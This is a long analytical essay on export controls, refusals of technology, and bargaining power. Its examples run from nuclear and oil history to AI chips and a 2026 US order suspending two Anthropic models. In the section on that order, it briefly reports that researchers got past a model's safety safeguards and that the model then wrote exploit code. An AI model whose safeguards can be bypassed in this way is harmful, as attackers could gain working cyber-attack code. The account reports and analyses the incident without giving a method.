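CoCom gave the Soviet Union nothing in return for what it withheld, but the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in force since 1970, was an exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted international inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 also promised to negotiate disarmament.

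The bargain was hard to keep because much peaceful nuclear technology is also weapons technology. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Ordinary reactor fuel needs about 4 per cent and a bomb about 90. By the standard formula for enrichment work, a plant that has made reactor fuel has already done about three quarters of the work needed for bomb material, because most of the work goes into removing the first large quantity of unusable uranium. A plant that separates plutonium from used fuel brings a country similarly close to a weapon.

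In May 1974 India, which had never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device. Its plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. The next year seven supplier governments, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under guidelines published in 1978, members sell items on a "trigger list" only under international inspection and use restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. They tell one another about refusals so that a buyer cannot simply try the next supplier. In 1992 they added a list of goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses and began requiring most buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspection.

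Developing countries complained that suppliers had privately narrowed the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after buyers had signed it. A country could join the treaty, pass every inspection and still find nobody willing to sell it an enrichment plant. The suppliers replied that Article IV protects only activities consistent with the ban on weapons, and that it does not oblige any particular country to sell a given machine. The wording supports them, since it promises the fullest "possible" exchange and leaves suppliers to judge what is possible. This also let suppliers share less while buyers remained bound by their promise not to acquire weapons.

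The Nuclear Suppliers Group weakened its own case in 2008 by exempting India from the rule that buyers must open all their nuclear sites to international inspection. India had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested weapons again in 1998. Its market and diplomatic weight won it much of the trade that the treaty was supposed to offer in return for giving up nuclear weapons.

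### Four refusals and their substitutes

India's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur, used two American reactors that ran on enriched uranium. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply the fuel for thirty years, and India agreed to use no other. In 1978 Congress passed a law against nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection, which India refused to do. President Carter got one more shipment approved in 1980, when the Senate upheld his decision by two votes. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, under the inspections already in place at Tarapur, and India kept the reactors running without opening all its nuclear sites to inspection.

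India built most of its later reactors to a Canadian design that burns natural uranium and so needs no foreign enrichment plant. But Indian mines could not supply enough uranium, and by 2008 many of the reactors were running at about half power. The shortage was a major reason India sought the exemption it received that year.

The United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a pair of French and German communications satellites, but restricted their use. The two governments had turned to Washington because Europe's own rocket, Europa, had failed to put a single satellite into orbit. Washington required them to use the satellites only for experiments and not to compete with Intelsat, the international satellite organisation in which American interests were dominant. American rockets launched the satellites in 1974 and 1975. France was already pressing for a new European rocket, and the conditions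 made its case much stronger. European governments approved Ariane in July 1973, with a budget of roughly 2 billion francs, most of it French. Ariane first flew in December 1979, and the first customer of the company that sold its launches was an American satellite operator.

In the mid-1980s India wanted a Cray X-MP/24 supercomputer, mainly to forecast the monsoon. American officials feared that it could also be used to design weapons, so they allowed only a smaller model with restrictions on its use. In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing and gave it three years and less than $30 million to build an alternative. In 1991 the centre presented the PARAM 8000, which linked many cheap processors instead of relying on a few very fast ones. It performed well on problems that programmers could split into parts. India still depended on a foreign supplier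 for the processors, which came from the British firm Inmos.

India took much longer to overcome the last refusal, which concerned an upper-stage engine it needed to lift heavy satellites. The engine burns liquid hydrogen and oxygen, which are so cold that seals, pumps and metals behave differently. In 1991 India agreed to buy engines and the know-how to make them from the Russian agency Glavkosmos. The United States objected under the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a supplier group formed in 1987, and imposed sanctions on both sides in 1992. India pointed out that such engines are poorly suited to missiles because they cannot be kept fuelled and ready. Russia wanted a place in the space station project and American permission to sell commercial launches, and in 1993 it withdrew the know-how and offered only finished engines. India's own version failed on its first flight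 in 2010 and succeeded in January 2014. In the meantime India paid Ariane to launch its heavier satellites.

| Refusal | Substitute | Time taken | Rough cost | Still foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel for Tarapur | French fuel | 4 years from the 1978 law | Small | All the fuel |
| Commercial use of Symphonie | Ariane | 6 years from approval to first flight | 2 billion francs planned | Very little |
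| Cray X-MP/24 | PARAM 8000 | 3 years | Under $30 million | Processors |
| Russian engine know-how | Indian cryogenic engine | 20 years | About $100 million planned, plus launches bought abroad | Finished engines, until 2014 |

How long India took to replace the technology it was refused depended mainly on what its engineers could buy elsewhere. For Tarapur, they bought the same fuel from another country, and for the PARAM supercomputer, they assembled available parts in a new way. The cryogenic engine required manufacturing and testing skills that nobody would sell. The United States stopped Russia's planned sale by offering Russia something worth more than the contract, and a single buyer has trouble matching such an offer.

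The cases above are famous because the buyers succeeded, so they don't show that refusal usually leads buyers to develop their own substitutes. Cases in which the buyer gave up get less attention. South Korea ordered a French plant for separating plutonium in the 1970s, cancelled it in 1976 under American pressure and never built one. Suppose suppliers refuse a hundred buyers, seventy give up, thirty try to build a substitute and fifteen succeed. Historians will write mostly about the fifteen, though the refusals achieved their purpose in the other eighty-five cases. Three of the four cases above also come from India, which had far more engineers and public money for such projects than most buyers. Refusals can also fail in ways that governments don't want to publicize. When France backed out of a similar plant for Pakistan in 1978, Pakistan pursued enrichment instead, using designs taken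 from a Dutch plant.

### American chip controls and China

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Netherlands and Japan, which make many of those machines, added controls in 2023, creating an arrangement that resembled a small CoCom. The evidence on chips suggests that the controls have delayed China by years. ASML has never had permission to ship its most advanced machines to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine but had not yet made working chips with it. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's.

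The delay in AI models is much shorter. Raschka's figures put the best Chinese open-weight model 64 days behind the best closed model when its weights came out. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose China's developers have 1/R as much effective computing power for training as American ones, counting both chips and better methods, and that this power grows by a factor of g each year on both sides. The lag in years is then

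L = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

With a fourfold disadvantage and tenfold yearly growth, the lag L is about seven months. With only twofold growth, it would be two years. When a field moves quickly, even a large shortage of chips produces a short lag, though a short lag can still matter. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in the British and American test of Kimi K3's hacking ability, the model also tried to write working attacks on 41 recent flaws in browser software. It never achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what the targeted program runs, while the best closed models did so on about twenty of the 41.

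In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (*Lawfare*, 2026), Graylin and Rosenwasser call the controls a cautionary tale because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while they were in force. They may be right that the controls pushed Chinese developers towards cheaper methods. But the gap might have narrowed sooner with free access to chips, so its narrowing does not show that the controls had no effect. They also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, where the Chinese share of use rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who shop around on price, so this probably overstates the Chinese share of the wider market.

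The push towards self-supply is clearer. When Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, although it was better than the domestic chips they could get. For several years, American export controls had reserved the home market for Chinese chipmakers, as Brazil's import ban had for its computer firms, except that a foreign government enforced the restriction. Chinese buyers had to use slower chips. Once the chipmakers had customers, Beijing had a reason to keep protecting them.

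Some chips are also sold through a grey market despite export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes this market as growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. A Chinese company can avoid importing chips altogether by renting them in a third country. The US Commerce Department targeted this practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

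The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, though exporters must report the sales. A data centre in São Paulo can therefore get chips more easily if an American cloud company owns it than if a Brazilian one does. The exemption gives American companies an advantage in countries that want computing power of their own, whether or not the rule reduces smuggling.

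The US government has also given up export controls in trade negotiations. In September 2025 it extended restrictions on listed foreign companies to their affiliates, then suspended the change that November during a trade truce with China. A notice from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

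### The order against Fable and Mythos

Until June 2026, the American government had applied export controls to AI chips but had not enforced any on model weights. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have required licences for the weights of the largest closed models, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May. Until then, nobody had enforced export controls on the use of a running model either.

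At the start of June, foreign access was widening. Since April Anthropic had let about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to repair their own software. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, including operators of power, water and health systems. On the same day President Trump signed an executive order that set up a channel for the government to review powerful models before release. Latham & Watkins, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, stressed that the review was voluntary and that the order created no mandatory licensing.

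On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests about hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any "foreign person" could use either model. This covered foreigners abroad, people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

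Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept running, and most customers could use the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, some businesses that had built Fable into their work stopped in the middle of tasks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to check whether any of their software called the suspended models even though no one had chosen them.

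The security case for the export controls drew on work by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards, and the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code that exploited one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, argued that the technique made a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (quoted in Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. There was also a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, which Tech Policy Press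 treats with caution in *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. If governments recalled every model with a narrow weakness, it argued, no developer could release anything. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic later tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the White House to lift the order. Drawing on the dispute, the Center for Data Innovation argued in *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) that before restricting any closed American model, the government should have to show that the same capability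 is not already available in open-weight or foreign models.

In Anthropic's tests, this technique gave attackers nothing new, but the next one might not be as harmless. Fable and Mythos were the same model underneath, so a serious enough flaw in Fable's safeguards would have given anyone access to Mythos's abilities. The officials were therefore concerned about a real danger. But they published no evidence, and they lifted the order once Anthropic had blocked the reported technique, which suggests that the order was broader than the danger required. Politics also made their motives hard to judge, because the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order.

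### Whether a prompt is an export

Lutnick relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when an item might end up with the military-intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used these powers to stop users such as a British hospital or a Canadian law firm from using a commercial service, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for controls this broad.

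Both powers apply to exports, so the order depended on whether a foreigner who types a question into an AI model has received an export. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But the rules concern a "release" of the technology itself, and *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that a user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or code. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the department already had that power.

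The government's best reply is that selling answers passes on some of the technology, because a competitor can train its own model on enough of them, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay rejects this by analogy with software. Engineers can, with great effort, work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein was more favourable to the government and thought it had at least a plausible case that particular answers, such as working attack code, could themselves be controlled technology. That theory would justify blocking those answers, but not denying the whole model to foreigners who use it for tasks such as writing letters.

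On 23 June an American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Three days later Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic restored the model to a group of American organisations that run critical infrastructure, but Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June the government withdrew the order, and Fable returned worldwide the next day after nineteen days offline.

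Anthropic secured the withdrawal by adding safeguards and making promises to the American government. A new filter blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also caused more refusals of harmless programming requests. The company promised earlier access to its strongest models, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and a large allocation of computing power for their research. Foreign governments had no part in the settlement, and the foreign organisations in Anthropic's programme were still waiting for Mythos 5.

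The order ended quickly partly because it hurt Americans too. If providers learn to check nationality, the next government that wants to cut off foreigners can do so without disrupting customers at home, and will face much less pressure to relent.

### From an order to requests

On 25 June, before its intervention with Anthropic had ended, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) described this as the government's first such request before a release. About 20 companies got access the next day. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government had approved them, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their names. The White House cleared a general release after further tests, and *ChatGPT creator to launch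 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gave the date as 9 July. The delay lasted about two weeks and involved no licence or published rule. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary such a review can be once the government has shown what it may do to a company that resists.

Competitors quickly used the episode in their marketing. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as a model without borders. The Japanese company Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser see these launches as a response to American policy, but large models take too long to train for the order to have changed more than the timing and the advertising. CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* argues that the order also made European and Asian customers look for less erratic suppliers. That is plausible, and an open-weight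 model is the obvious alternative, but the evidence so far is mostly statements rather than cancelled contracts.

Satellite navigation better shows how such doubts work over time. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, although it was allied with the United States throughout. Symphonie involved an actual condition on a contract, but with GPS the possibility of refusal was enough to make allies spend billions on a substitute that took well over a decade to finish.

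The June order has so far produced little law. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to write standards for restricting a model, and the Center for Data Innovation was still asking for them in August. A new presidential task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. The November rule covers remote use of chips, not models. It avoids the June order's doubtful legal theory by attaching the licence to the chips in the data centre, which are plainly goods.

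Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, describes reports in late September that the White House had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request. The institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first, and added, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already kept its next model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute.

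The White House has a defensible reason for wanting access to new models first, since a few weeks' head start lets it repair its own systems before anyone else learns what a model can do. But British hospitals and power stations run much of the same software, and the delay left their defenders waiting. By 11 October the administration had reversed itself, according to a *Telegraph* report carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented. A month later *Locked in*, from the British think tank IPPR, still listed the White House's request that developers stop giving the institute early access among its reasons for treating a cut-off of critical systems as a realistic possibility. Developers give that access voluntarily, so Britain had no contract or treaty to invoke.

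## Leverage, host bargains and pooled programmes

Britain could ask for early access to new models but not insist on it, because it offered the developers little that they needed. A dependent country bargains better when its supplier needs something from it, or when it acts with other countries in the same position. Oil-producing countries eventually took over an industry that foreign companies had run, and European governments pooled money and factories to build Airbus. Earlier or parallel failures explain a good deal about both successes.

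### Iran's nationalisation and the boycott

Foreign companies first gained control of Middle Eastern oil through concessions, contracts that gave one company the sole right to find and sell the oil in a large area for decades. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (now BP) held Iran's concession under 1933 terms that ran until 1993. Painter and Brew (2023), in *The Oil Issue in Iran*, report that between 1933 and 1948 the company earned £115 million in net profit and paid £118 million in tax to Britain and £69 million to Iran. Iran received about 23 per cent of the three sums combined.

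Venezuela set a better standard in 1948, when oil companies agreed to split profits equally with its government. An American company could accept such a deal at little cost because American law let it count what it paid abroad against its American tax. On $100 of profit, with the host taking half and a home tax rate of 50 per cent, it paid the host $50, owed nothing at home and kept the other $50. British law gave no such credit, so a British company might have paid tax on the remaining $50 and kept only $25. When Saudi Arabia got a fifty-fifty deal from American companies in December 1950, the American treasury in effect paid for much of it.

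Anglo-Iranian offered to raise Iran's royalty from four shillings a ton to six and leave the rest of the concession unchanged. Iran's parliament never ratified the offer. Mohammad Mosaddeq, who led the nationalists, became prime minister in spring 1951, and on 1 May the shah signed a law nationalising the oil industry.

The company withdrew, Britain imposed an embargo, and the other large oil companies supported the embargo. Iran's exports fell from more than 600,000 barrels a day to zero by the end of the year (Brew, *Oil and the US Decision to Overthrow Mosaddeq*, 2024). Iran had been producing a tenth of the world's oil, by Time magazine's estimate, but the companies had wells elsewhere. The Press' *Oilfields in Kuwait* (1951) reported that Kuwait, which had produced nothing before 1946, was pumping at Iran's record rate by August. The American government helped to redirect supplies while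 it tried to broker a settlement (Brew, *The Mosaddeq Challenge*, 2022).

A producer's power to hurt its customers depends on a subtraction:

shortage = W − S

W is the supply it withholds and S is the extra that others can bring to market in time. In 1951 S grew to match W within months, so the boycott hurt Iran far more than its customers. Oil had provided about a third of the government's budget and three quarters of its foreign currency. Iran had been producing about 32 million tons a year, and the CIA thought it could still sell three to seven million through independent tankers, at steep discounts.

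Talks broke down over compensation. Mosaddeq was willing to pay for the physical installations, worth around $30 million, but Britain also wanted the profits the company would have earned until the concession expired. American officials estimated that such an award would exceed $1 billion, and doubted that it would last long under any successor government. In August 1953 Iranian officers and the shah's supporters overthrew Mosaddeq with American and British help. Brew attributes the American decision to help to fear of communism and a wish to get Iran's oil flowing again without damaging the companies' hold on the world market. In 1954 a consortium of foreign companies took over running Iran's oilfields and shared the profits equally with Iran, the same split that Saudi Arabia had obtained four years earlier without nationalising anything.

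### The obsolescing bargain

The American economist Raymond Vernon explained in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) why hosts nevertheless tend to gain power over time. Before a company invests, it can choose among countries, so the host has to offer it attractive terms. Once it has drilled wells, for example, it cannot take them away, and local engineers are learning to run them. The government can then raise taxes, demand shares or take over the business, a pattern Vernon called the obsolescing bargain.

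Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2026), in *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement*, a working draft, express the host's choice as a condition. The host honours the deal as long as

δ × V ≥ (1 − e) × G

G is what the host government could seize today, V is what the deal will be worth to it from the next period on, δ is the weight it gives to later income, and e is the chance that a court or a foreign navy reverses the seizure. Suppose G is $100 million, V is $70 million and δ is 0.9, so the deal is worth $63 million to the government now. If e is 50%, a seizure is worth only $50 million, and the government leaves the company alone. If e falls to 10%, a seizure is worth $90 million, and the company can keep its wells only by raising V to at least $100 million.

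In Iran in 1951, e was high. From about 1967 the United States, Britain and France used force abroad much less often, and seizures of foreign companies in all industries rose from about 15 a year to 40. Paltseva and her colleagues compared 7,450 oil and gas fields run by 144 companies. In countries with weak checks on their rulers, American, British and French companies began taking two to four years longer to bring fields into production, and the hosts' share of the profits rose by about 20 percentage points. Companies from other rich countries, which had never had military backing, changed much less. The comparison is strong, but American, British and French companies also held most of the big old concessions, so some of the shift would probably have happened anyway.

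Vernon's model works best for raw materials. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes studies in which manufacturers kept their bargaining position by continuing to supply new technology. That keeps V high, since a government that seizes the factory loses the technology that would have followed. Mexico's government had the most power over foreign carmakers before they entered the country, and less once local suppliers depended on them. Even in mining, preparation helped. Chile nationalised the copper mines of two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda, in 1971. Kennecott had built up allies inside and outside Chile and received nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no allies in Chile and received none.

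### Why oil producers succeeded after 1970

Libya made the breakthrough. By 1969 it supplied a quarter of Western Europe's oil, according to the journalist Anthony Sampson. Its oil had little sulphur and did not have to pass through the Suez Canal, which the 1967 war had closed. In May 1970 damage to a pipeline in Syria interrupted Saudi supplies. Libya had also admitted many smaller companies, and *Strategies of Decolonization* (Dietrich 2021) describes its encouragement of competition between companies as a deliberate strategy.

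The officers who seized power in Libya in 1969 used that competition. They picked Occidental, an American company with almost no other oil abroad, and cut its permitted output. Occidental asked Exxon for cheap replacement oil, but Exxon refused. Unlike the company Iran had confronted, which could turn to Kuwait, Occidental had no alternative supply, and in September 1970 it accepted a higher price and a higher tax rate. The other companies in Libya soon gave way, and the Gulf states then demanded similar terms.

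Spare oil was also disappearing everywhere else. According to Painter's *Oil and geopolitics*, American output peaked in 1970, which ended the country's ability to supply its allies during an interruption. Clark calculates that the main Middle Eastern and African producers accounted for 47 per cent of non-communist output that year. Most of them belonged to the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), founded in 1960, where they compared terms and coordinated demands. If one nationalised its industry, its neighbours were now more likely to do the same than to replace its oil.

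| Arrangement | Who ran the oilfields | What the host received | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | The company | Mainly a royalty per ton | Iran, 1933 |
| Profit sharing | The company | Half the profit | Venezuela, 1948; Saudi Arabia, 1950 |
| Participation | The company, with the state as part-owner | Taxes and a share of the oil | Gulf states, 1972 agreement: 25 per cent, rising to 51 |
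| Takeover | The state, often with foreign contractors | The sale price, less costs and fees | Iran, 1973; Kuwait, 1975; Saudi Arabia, by 1980 |

Producers moved through the last two rows of the table in under a decade. When Iran took over operations again in 1973, the foreign companies became buyers of its oil, according to EBSCO. In an essay on a Harvard website, the political scientist Paasha Mahdavi writes that more than a quarter of the major oil-producing countries nationalised their industries between 1968 and 1978. By 2012 state companies controlled 73 to 95 per cent of the world's oil reserves, according to Mahdavi (2014). Saudi Arabia bought out its American partners in stages and kept their engineers and sales networks, both of which Iran had lost in 1951.

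The producers' success also led their customers to reduce their dependence on them. After Arab producers cut output in October 1973 and prices roughly quadrupled, importing countries founded the International Energy Agency and built up emergency stocks. High prices financed new fields in Alaska and the North Sea, and the oil price collapsed in 1986. By then the producers had lost much of their power over the market, although they still had their oilfields.

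### Comparing sovereign AI with sovereign oil

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* compares the oil and AI industries and finds the same language of partnership in both. Aramco, then American-owned, presented itself as a partner in building the Saudi nation, much as Nvidia offers every country a "sovereign" AI industry. The paper also argues that the formulas Anglo-Iranian used to calculate Iran's royalties helped the company keep control of the oil, because they turned arguments about who should control it into arguments about arithmetic. It suggests that the technical features of "sovereign" clouds, such as encryption and local storage, may similarly distract governments from the provider's ability to turn the service off.

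The argument about skills holds up best. After nationalisation, oil producers still relied on foreign expertise because most of their staff had learned to operate particular suppliers' machines rather than to design their own. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. It also charges for commercial use of its model-building software, starting at $4,500 per chip per year. At that price, a government with 10,000 chips would pay $45 million a year, and its engineers would be learning tools that tie them to one chip designer. The researchers suggest measuring how much of what a country learns would transfer to another supplier. Aramco, now state-owned, scores its own suppliers on local training, research and wages.

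The comparison is weaker on bargaining power. Oil companies came to the Gulf to buy the oil under the host's land, whereas AI companies mostly come to sell. The researchers acknowledge this, but reply that AI companies also extract things, such as data. However, a country's data is seldom scarce in the way Libya's oil was, and a company can often collect it through ordinary use of its product. The analogy fits much better when a company wants to build data centres, because it then needs electricity and land, which the host controls.

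### What a data centre gives its host

OpenAI announced several such projects in 2025 under the name Stargate. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is to build a one-gigawatt site for OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle to run. The site was under construction in November 2025, according to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026). For the Norwegian project, OpenAI and its partners promised local start-ups and scientists priority access and offered surplus capacity to users elsewhere in northern Europe.

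On Vernon's account, the host's position should improve once the building stands, but the condition for honouring a deal shows why the improvement may be small. Suppose a $10 billion site consists of $7 billion of chips and $3 billion of buildings and power connections. If the chips lose 30 per cent of their value each year, they are worth $2.4 billion after three years, whereas an oilfield of the same age may have decades of production left. A government that seized the site would also get the chips without the model, because the company can delete its weights before anybody enters the building. And it would lose the next generation of chips and models, which keeps V high, as it did for manufacturers.

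The chips would still have some use, because the host could run an open-weight model on them if it had engineers who could take over the machines and the software was not locked. The host also keeps control of the electricity and could cut supply, as Libya cut output. But a company with spare capacity can send its users' requests to another country within hours, so the threat becomes serious only when computing power is short worldwide and S is close to zero.

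Hosts therefore have the most leverage before construction starts, as Mexico did with the carmakers, and again when the company wants to expand or replace its chips. Many waste it by competing to offer incentives. Eden and her colleagues describe cities doing this to attract foreign investment, and countries with cheap electricity now do it to attract data centres. A company that dislikes Norway's conditions can turn to Sweden or Canada. The Andean countries tried to prevent that kind of competition with a common code, which lasted only as long as they all preferred control to investment.

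A host could ask for several things in return for a site, and they differ greatly in what they are worth during a cut-off.

| What the host asks for | In normal times | If the company's government orders a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and jobs | Income | Some income stops |
| Priority access to the company's models | Useful in a shortage | Worth nothing, since the order overrides the promise |
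| A share of the site's computing time | Can run any model the host chooses | Lasts only if the host can keep running the machines |
| Ownership of some of the chips | The same, at a higher price | The host keeps the chips and can run downloaded models |

A host's share taken as computing power resembles the oil that Gulf states received through participation agreements. A tenth of a 500-megawatt site is 50 megawatts, enough to run 25,000 chips if each uses about two kilowatts, including cooling and networking. Noetra, Japan's national programme for industrial AI, plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), so a tenth of one large site would be comparable to a national project. The chips would still need an American export licence, and Washington could refuse one to a host whose terms it disliked.

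### Chokepoints and retaliation

Some middle powers already supply products that AI developers need. Brookings lists lithography machines, optics, measuring equipment, silicon wafers and high-bandwidth memory among those from Europe, Japan and South Korea. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed beside an AI processor to feed it data fast enough that it does not sit idle. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it, and the American company Micron makes the rest of what leading chip designers buy.

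| What a government could withhold | Main holder | How soon AI developers would feel it | What the holder would risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finest lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML) | Months for servicing, years for new factories | American parts for the machines; access to American chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Probably within months, as stocks run out | A leading export; a military alliance |
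| Refined rare earths | China | Weeks to months | Further American controls on chips |
| Electricity for data centres | Many countries | Hours if capacity is short, otherwise hardly at all | Future investment |

China has shown that a chokepoint can work. In April and October 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and chipmaking equipment. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) describes how the October rules also required licences for foreign products containing traces of Chinese material. In a truce that November, Beijing suspended the October rules and Washington suspended its controls on affiliates of blacklisted companies. China refines most of the world's rare earths, and other countries would need years to replace it. It could also withstand retaliation because it was already cut off from the best American chips and had less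 to lose.

The Netherlands fared much worse in the same weeks. In late September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner would move technology and production abroad. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in China, which packaged most of the company's chips. The chips were cheap and simple, but European carmakers had no quick substitute and warned that they would have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. It had a good legal case and the company was on Dutch soil, but China controlled a later step in the supply chain.

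A government that withheld ASML's machines from American chipmakers would be exposed in the same way. The light source in those machines comes from an ASML subsidiary in California, and American export rules cover some equipment made abroad with American technology. Brookings expects that even a cautious alliance of middle powers could provoke licence conditions on AI processors, stricter cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors or pressure through security ties. Losing access to models and cloud services would do harm within a day, while a lack of Dutch machines would affect new chip factories in Arizona only later.

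Brookings advises against using these positions as leverage at all. That seems right for everyday disputes, and the oil producers' later history supports it. ASML, SK Hynix and TSMC, the spin-off from Taiwan's state laboratory, became indispensable by selling reliably to everyone. A single politically motivated stoppage would give their customers a reason to pay for substitutes, as importers paid for North Sea oil. But a chokepoint has no deterrent effect if its owner would never use it. The threat to use it is most believable as a response to a cut-off that has already happened, because the country then has less to lose.

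### Airbus and the price of a shared industry

Countries that have no chokepoint, or are unwilling to use the one they have, can pool their efforts. In the late 1960s no European aircraft maker sold enough planes to match Boeing's cost per plane, because designing an airliner costs about the same whether the maker sells fifty or five hundred. In May 1969 France and West Germany agreed to develop a wide-bodied, twin-engine plane for busy short routes, a type that no American company was making. Britain had just withdrawn because it doubted that the plane would sell, but the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a contractor because it was the best at designing wings.

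Airbus Industrie, founded in December 1970, at first made almost nothing itself. French factories built the nose and centre section and assembled the plane in Toulouse. German factories built most of the fuselage, and Spain supplied the horizontal tail. The partners negotiated the price of each part, and Airbus sold the finished aircraft and dealt with customers. Each national company could lose money on its own part, but none could sell its part without the others.

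Governments paid most of the early development cost through loans that the companies repaid out of sales. A government that lends $1 billion and gets back $2 million per plane recovers its money after 500 sales, but loses $600 million if only 200 sell. Taxpayers carried the risk that the plane would fail, a risk private banks would not have taken on those terms.

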